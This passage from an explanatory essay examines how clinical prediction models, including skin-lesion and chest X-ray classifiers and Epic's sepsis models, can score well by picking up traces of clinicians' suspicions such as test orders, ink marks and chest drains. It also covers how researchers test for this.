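| High, 4 p.m. | 91.4% |
| Normal, less than a day after the previous test | 78.9% |
| Low, at least a year after the previous test | 97.4% |
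| High, at least a year after the previous test | 95.3% |

Doctors seldom order this test in the middle of the night, or repeat it within a day, unless they think the patient is sick. Patients staying in the hospital also have more early-morning tests than patients visiting a clinic, but this difference explained only some of the pattern.

Whether a test was ordered, regardless of its result, was associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests. Patients who had the test were more likely to die for 211 of these and less likely to die for the other 22, which included tests typical of routine checkups. A model therefore has to learn what each kind of order usually means.

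These models were deliberately simple and each covered one kind of test, so they don't show that timing would matter more than results in a model that combined many tests. But they show how easily a researcher could mistake a doctor's behavior for biology. In an example from *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, researchers attributed a daily rise and fall in critically ill patients' blood sugar to the body clock, but later work traced at least part of it to more frequent testing of the sicker patients.

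Researchers have tried to measure this influence in some newer models. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a model that estimates missing test results before making a prediction. The model's input still partly reveals which tests doctors ordered, so the researchers ran separate analyses to measure how much this information contributed.

### Predicting from the bill

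In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) distinguish clinician-initiated data from everything else in a record. These data result from a clinician's decision or insight, such as a diagnosis, a prescription or an order that isn't routine for that kind of patient. Routine orders and physical measurements don't count. An unplanned blood test in the middle of the night is clinician-initiated, but its result is not, because it depends on the patient's body.

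To test how well a model could perform using clinicians' actions alone, the researchers used hospital charges. A bill might list a chest X-ray, two troponin tests and an aspirin tablet, but not what the X-ray showed or how high the troponin was. (Troponin is a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle.) The researchers had data on 42.9 million admissions to 973 US hospitals, and gave their main model the first day's charges along with demographic and admission details. They compared it with other researchers' published models, which were trained on full records, including vital signs, test results and notes.

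The usual score for such models is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen well one, with ties counting half. Suppose three sick patients score 9, 7 and 4, and two well patients score 5 and 2. The sick patient scores higher in five of the six sick-well pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

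| Outcome | AUROC from charges and admission details | AUROC from full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in the hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Long stay | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The model came close to the benchmark even though it used no test results and only included charges up to midnight. For a patient who arrived at 11:30 p.m., it had half an hour of data, while the full-record models had 24 hours.

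The comparison doesn't isolate the value of clinicians' suspicions, though. The full records contained clinicians' actions as well as measurements, and no model in the study used measurements alone. The benchmark came from different patients at two hospitals. Charges also include routine tests, and the researchers couldn't tell which charges reflected a clinician's judgment. Simpler models that used only patients' demographics and how they had been admitted already achieved most of the benchmark's performance, so much of the 0.89 may have little to do with what doctors did on the first day.

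In a further experiment, a model trained only on patients with heart attacks predicted those patients' outcomes better than a model trained on all patients. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest that clinicians can take the same action for different reasons in different groups of patients, which makes it harder for a general model to infer what a clinician was thinking.

They also describe how such a model could mislead a doctor. Suppose a doctor orders a test for a dangerous condition and the result is normal. The doctor rules the condition out, but a model that relies on the order still rates the patient as high risk. The doctor may then order more tests to find out why, which gives the model more apparent signs of danger.

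### Ink marks and chest drains

Medical images can also contain traces of a clinician's suspicion. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a skin cancer classifier already approved as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed each of 130 moles and melanomas with and without violet surgical ink beside it. They also cropped the photographs to remove the ink.

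| Photographs | Melanomas caught, of 23 | Harmless moles flagged, of 107 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

Because the researchers added the ink themselves, the extra false alarms can't be due to doctors having marked the more worrying moles. The model probably learned to associate ink with melanoma because marks were more common beside melanomas in the training images, though the experiment didn't test this explanation. AUROC fell only slightly while false alarms more than tripled, because the ink raised the scores of harmless moles and melanomas alike. This left much of the ranking intact but pushed many harmless moles over the alarm threshold.

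A chest drain is a stronger trace of clinicians' actions than an ink mark, because it is part of a treatment. Doctors insert one to let air out of the chest when a lung has collapsed. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in patients without drains.

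The model's AUROC for collapsed lungs was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Since 80 percent of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated. The model was worse at finding untreated patients, who were in the most danger.

Cases with drains might also have been easier for some other reason. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides better evidence that models respond to the drain itself. Its models were more confident that a lung had collapsed whenever the picture showed a drain, whether or not the lung had collapsed.

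Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, studied a model that had learned from both medical images and text. They left its image network unchanged and trained simple classifiers on 17 of the network's layers. The final classifier's AUROC was 0.840 for patients with drains and 0.812 for those without. Among patients whose lungs had not collapsed, confidence was again higher for those with drains, but only in the later layers.

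That gap is much smaller than the one in 2019, but this doesn't show that newer models have solved the problem. Pedersen and colleagues compared sick and well patients within each group, and a drain can't help tell patients apart when everyone in the group has one. Many of their drain labels also came from software. When they inspected five images, three that the software had labeled as drain-free contained a drain.

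*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) uses drains to test a method for reducing shortcuts. It trains models on X-rays in which 75 percent of collapsed lungs have a drain, then tests them on X-rays in which drains are equally common among sick and well patients. *RoentMod* (2025) notes that devices such as pacemakers and tubes are often easier to detect than the disease and can affect a model's predictions more.

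Researchers have to find such cues before they can remove them. For *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (2026), people traced every ink mark in a large public collection of skin images by hand. But removing ink alone may not be enough. *CAMEO* (2026) describes an earlier study in which skin classifiers stayed accurate after researchers had removed the mole or melanoma from the picture. The likely remaining clues were ink, rulers, hair and the borders of the image.

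### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals use software that warns staff about patients at risk. Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, released a widely used sepsis model in 2018. Its inputs included antibiotics, which doctors give when they already suspect an infection.

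*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this model could identify patients before clinicians did. Its AUROC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When the researchers also excluded predictions made after the first evidence that clinicians were planning treatment, the AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. According to Becker's Hospital Review, accuracy was 53 percent for predictions made before clinicians ordered a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood.

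Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspected that the model's input "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis". An Epic spokesperson replied that other organizations had studied the model in different workflows and reported benefits for patients. Smith argues in *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, an article from the University of Michigan, that late predictions are unlikely to change what clinicians do when they already suspect sepsis.

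*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this problem from data leakage, in which a model uses information that didn't exist at the time of the prediction. Leakage is also common. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) cites a review in which 37 of 92 studies predicted events during a hospital stay from diagnosis codes that staff finalized only after the patient went home. The paper's own experiment gave medical language models complete records and asked them what to do at earlier points in the stay. In 51.2 percent of these decisions, the models explicitly relied on results that did not yet exist.

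A doctor's order isn't leakage if it is already in the record when the model makes its prediction, so a check for future information would not flag it. The model may still be useless before the order is placed, and researchers have to test it on predictions made before then to find out.

### The updated model

In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can tune to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. They moved the cutoff earlier, from the time a patient met the sepsis criteria to the first order for antibiotics, a culture, or a test for lactate, which can build up in the blood during severe illness. If none of these orders came before the patient met the criteria, they kept the original cutoff.

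| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before sepsis criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before antibiotic order | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before lactate order | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| AUROC before culture order | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| AUROC before the earliest of these | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Median warning before the earliest of these | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |

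With the earliest cutoff, the second version's AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03, compared with 0.15 for the first version in the study by Kamran and colleagues. On the visits in the new study, the first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 before patients met the sepsis criteria. The second version therefore seems to rank patients well without these three kinds of order.

That doesn't prove it identifies patients before anyone is worried about them. Yang and colleagues point out that an order is only a stand-in for awareness. A worried nurse may check a patient's temperature and blood pressure more often well before a doctor orders a culture, and removing the order from the input would leave those extra measurements. Conversely, some orders come from routine screening rather than suspicion.

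The lead times also make the alerts seem more useful than they would be on a ward. They cover only patients whom the model flagged correctly, at a threshold chosen to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases. Even among those patients, a quarter of the warnings in Oregon came essentially no earlier than the first order. At the same threshold, 74 to 87 percent of all flagged patients never met the criteria for sepsis. Staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would meet the criteria within 12 hours.

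The figures also leave out 10 to 30 percent of the sepsis cases, depending on the health system. These patients met the criteria within an hour, before a blood count was available, and Epic advises against using the model's scores at that stage.

### What counts as sepsis

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version on 198,494 visits to nine hospitals in one Massachusetts health system. The model ran silently, so its scores couldn't affect what clinicians did. The researchers compared the same scores with three definitions of sepsis:

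| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reports | 1.2% | 0.94 | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health monitoring | 2.0% | 0.85 | 1.4 hours |

The model was trained on the Sepsis-3 definition but had a higher AUROC on SEP-1. Its alerts were correct most often under Sepsis-3, partly because more patients met that definition.

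The results also depended on which order was used as the cutoff. Counting only predictions made before orders for cultures or intravenous antibiotics had little or no effect on AUROC under any definition, but counting only those made before the first lactate order lowered the AUROC for Sepsis-3 from 0.89 to 0.75. The paper's discussion reports no significant loss of performance before clinical recognition, which fits the results for cultures and antibiotics but not the lactate result.

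The drop of 0.14 may partly reflect a difference in the patients analyzed, not just the contribution of clinicians' suspicion. Another measure, which is higher when a larger share of the patients a model flags are sick, rose from 0.24 to 0.38. This suggests that the lactate analysis contained a higher proportion of patients with sepsis, perhaps because doctors had been worried about most of the patients in it.

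Ranking patients is harder when all of them look ill. In the full analysis, patients went home from the emergency department in 68 percent of visits, and most of them were easy to score below someone with sepsis. Among patients admitted to the hospital through the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75 even without a cutoff. The lactate result may therefore reflect a harder comparison as much as the loss of a cue. Yang and colleagues similarly warn that moving the cutoff changes which patients and predictions the analysis includes, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of clinical judgment.

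A more basic difficulty is that clinicians help create the label. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only after clinicians have both ordered a culture and given antibiotics. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their study therefore missed any patient with sepsis whom nobody treated. An alert could matter most for these patients. As with the kitchen clips labeled by what the person picked up, the cue and the label partly come from the same human decision, so a model could score well by predicting whom doctors will treat.

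Staff saw the new model's alerts in that study, unlike in the silent one. An alert might have led a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which would help the patient meet the definition and make the alert look correct. Sepsis rates didn't change noticeably after the hospitals switched to the new version, which is some evidence against a large effect. But the hospitals had already used alerts from the first version, so the comparison doesn't show what would have happened without alerts.

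Doctors may also act well before the official onset of sepsis. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and recommended when to start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the official onset, as defined by Sepsis-3. Clinicians may suspect sepsis sooner when reading a case for a survey than on a busy ward, but the result suggests that a warning a few hours before the official onset could still come too late to tell a doctor anything new.

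### Planning beds and alerting doctors

When a model infers a doctor's suspicion from an order, how useful its prediction is depends on what the recipient already knows. The order adds almost no information for the doctor who wrote it, because the doctor already knows the worry behind it, but it can add a lot for a manager who has to find beds for the next day.

Suppose half of the patients with an unplanned lactate order end up in intensive care, compared with 2 percent of other patients. If 10 patients in a 100-bed hospital have such orders, a manager should expect about 7 transfers to intensive care (10 × 0.5 + 90 × 0.02). If only 2 patients have them, the expected number falls to about 3. The forecast is useful to the manager even though it comes from the doctors' judgment. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest using models based on clinicians' actions for staffing and for estimating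 how sick a hospital's patients are overall.

Such a forecast works only while doctors keep ordering tests for the same reasons. If the hospital began measuring lactate in every patient on arrival, a rule that treated routine and unplanned orders alike would predict 50 transfers. A hospital with different ordering habits could have the same problem on the first day it used the model. Yang and colleagues add that these cues may be missing where staff or expertise is scarce, which is also where an early alert would be most valuable.

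An alert for the treating doctor, by contrast, should add to what the doctor already knows, early enough to change treatment. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues argue that a model meant to guide individual decisions should at least outperform one that sees only clinicians' actions. Even an alert that repeats one clinician's suspicion might help if it reaches a colleague who didn't share it or a nurse starting a new shift, but we can't tell from AUROC whether this happens.

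Comparing the two kinds of information can also reveal mistakes. Suppose a model that reads lung scans finds signs of a dangerous blood clot, while a model trained on clinicians' actions predicts low risk because the doctor has ordered no treatment. Either the first model has misread the scan or the doctor has missed something. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues propose using such disagreements to decide which cases need another look. Combining both sources in a single score could hide these disagreements.

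Better predictions don't guarantee better care. Dutta and colleagues found only one study linking Epic's model to fewer deaths. In that study, the odds of dying from sepsis in the hospital fell by 44 percent after alerts were introduced. But the study identified patients from billing codes, and staff who were more alert to sepsis may have begun to record milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if treatment hadn't improved.

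### Suspicions and wishes

Hospital models are easier to check than a robot that tries to infer what someone wants to drink, because researchers can compare a predicted death or infection with what later happened. These studies show that an order can reveal what a clinician believes about a patient's health, but none recorded what the clinician was trying to achieve or what the patient had asked for, so they can't be used to check inferences about what either person wanted.

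Doctors can place the same order for different reasons. A doctor may repeat a blood test out of concern, because a protocol requires it, or because the patient asked. Agniel and colleagues note that payment rules can influence which codes doctors record, and that new diagnoses related to depression became far more common when there was a financial reward for screening. A model could use these records to predict an outcome without distinguishing the reasons behind them.

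Two patients might both go a day without blood tests, one who is recovering and will soon go home, and another who is dying and has asked for comfort instead of further treatment. A model that has learned to treat a lack of tests as a good sign would be wrong about the second patient. A better model might use the patient's pain medication to predict the death correctly, but it could do so without representing the patient's request. If it then recommended intensive care because of the high risk of death, the recommendation would go against that request.

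Except for the ink experiment, these studies observed cues that clinicians had produced for their own reasons. Like the student advising records, they can't separate the effect of a decision from the condition that prompted it. A randomized experiment could help with that but wouldn't reveal what patients wanted. For that, researchers would have to ask patients about their goals, keep the answers out of the model's input, and test whether the model could infer them from the care that followed.
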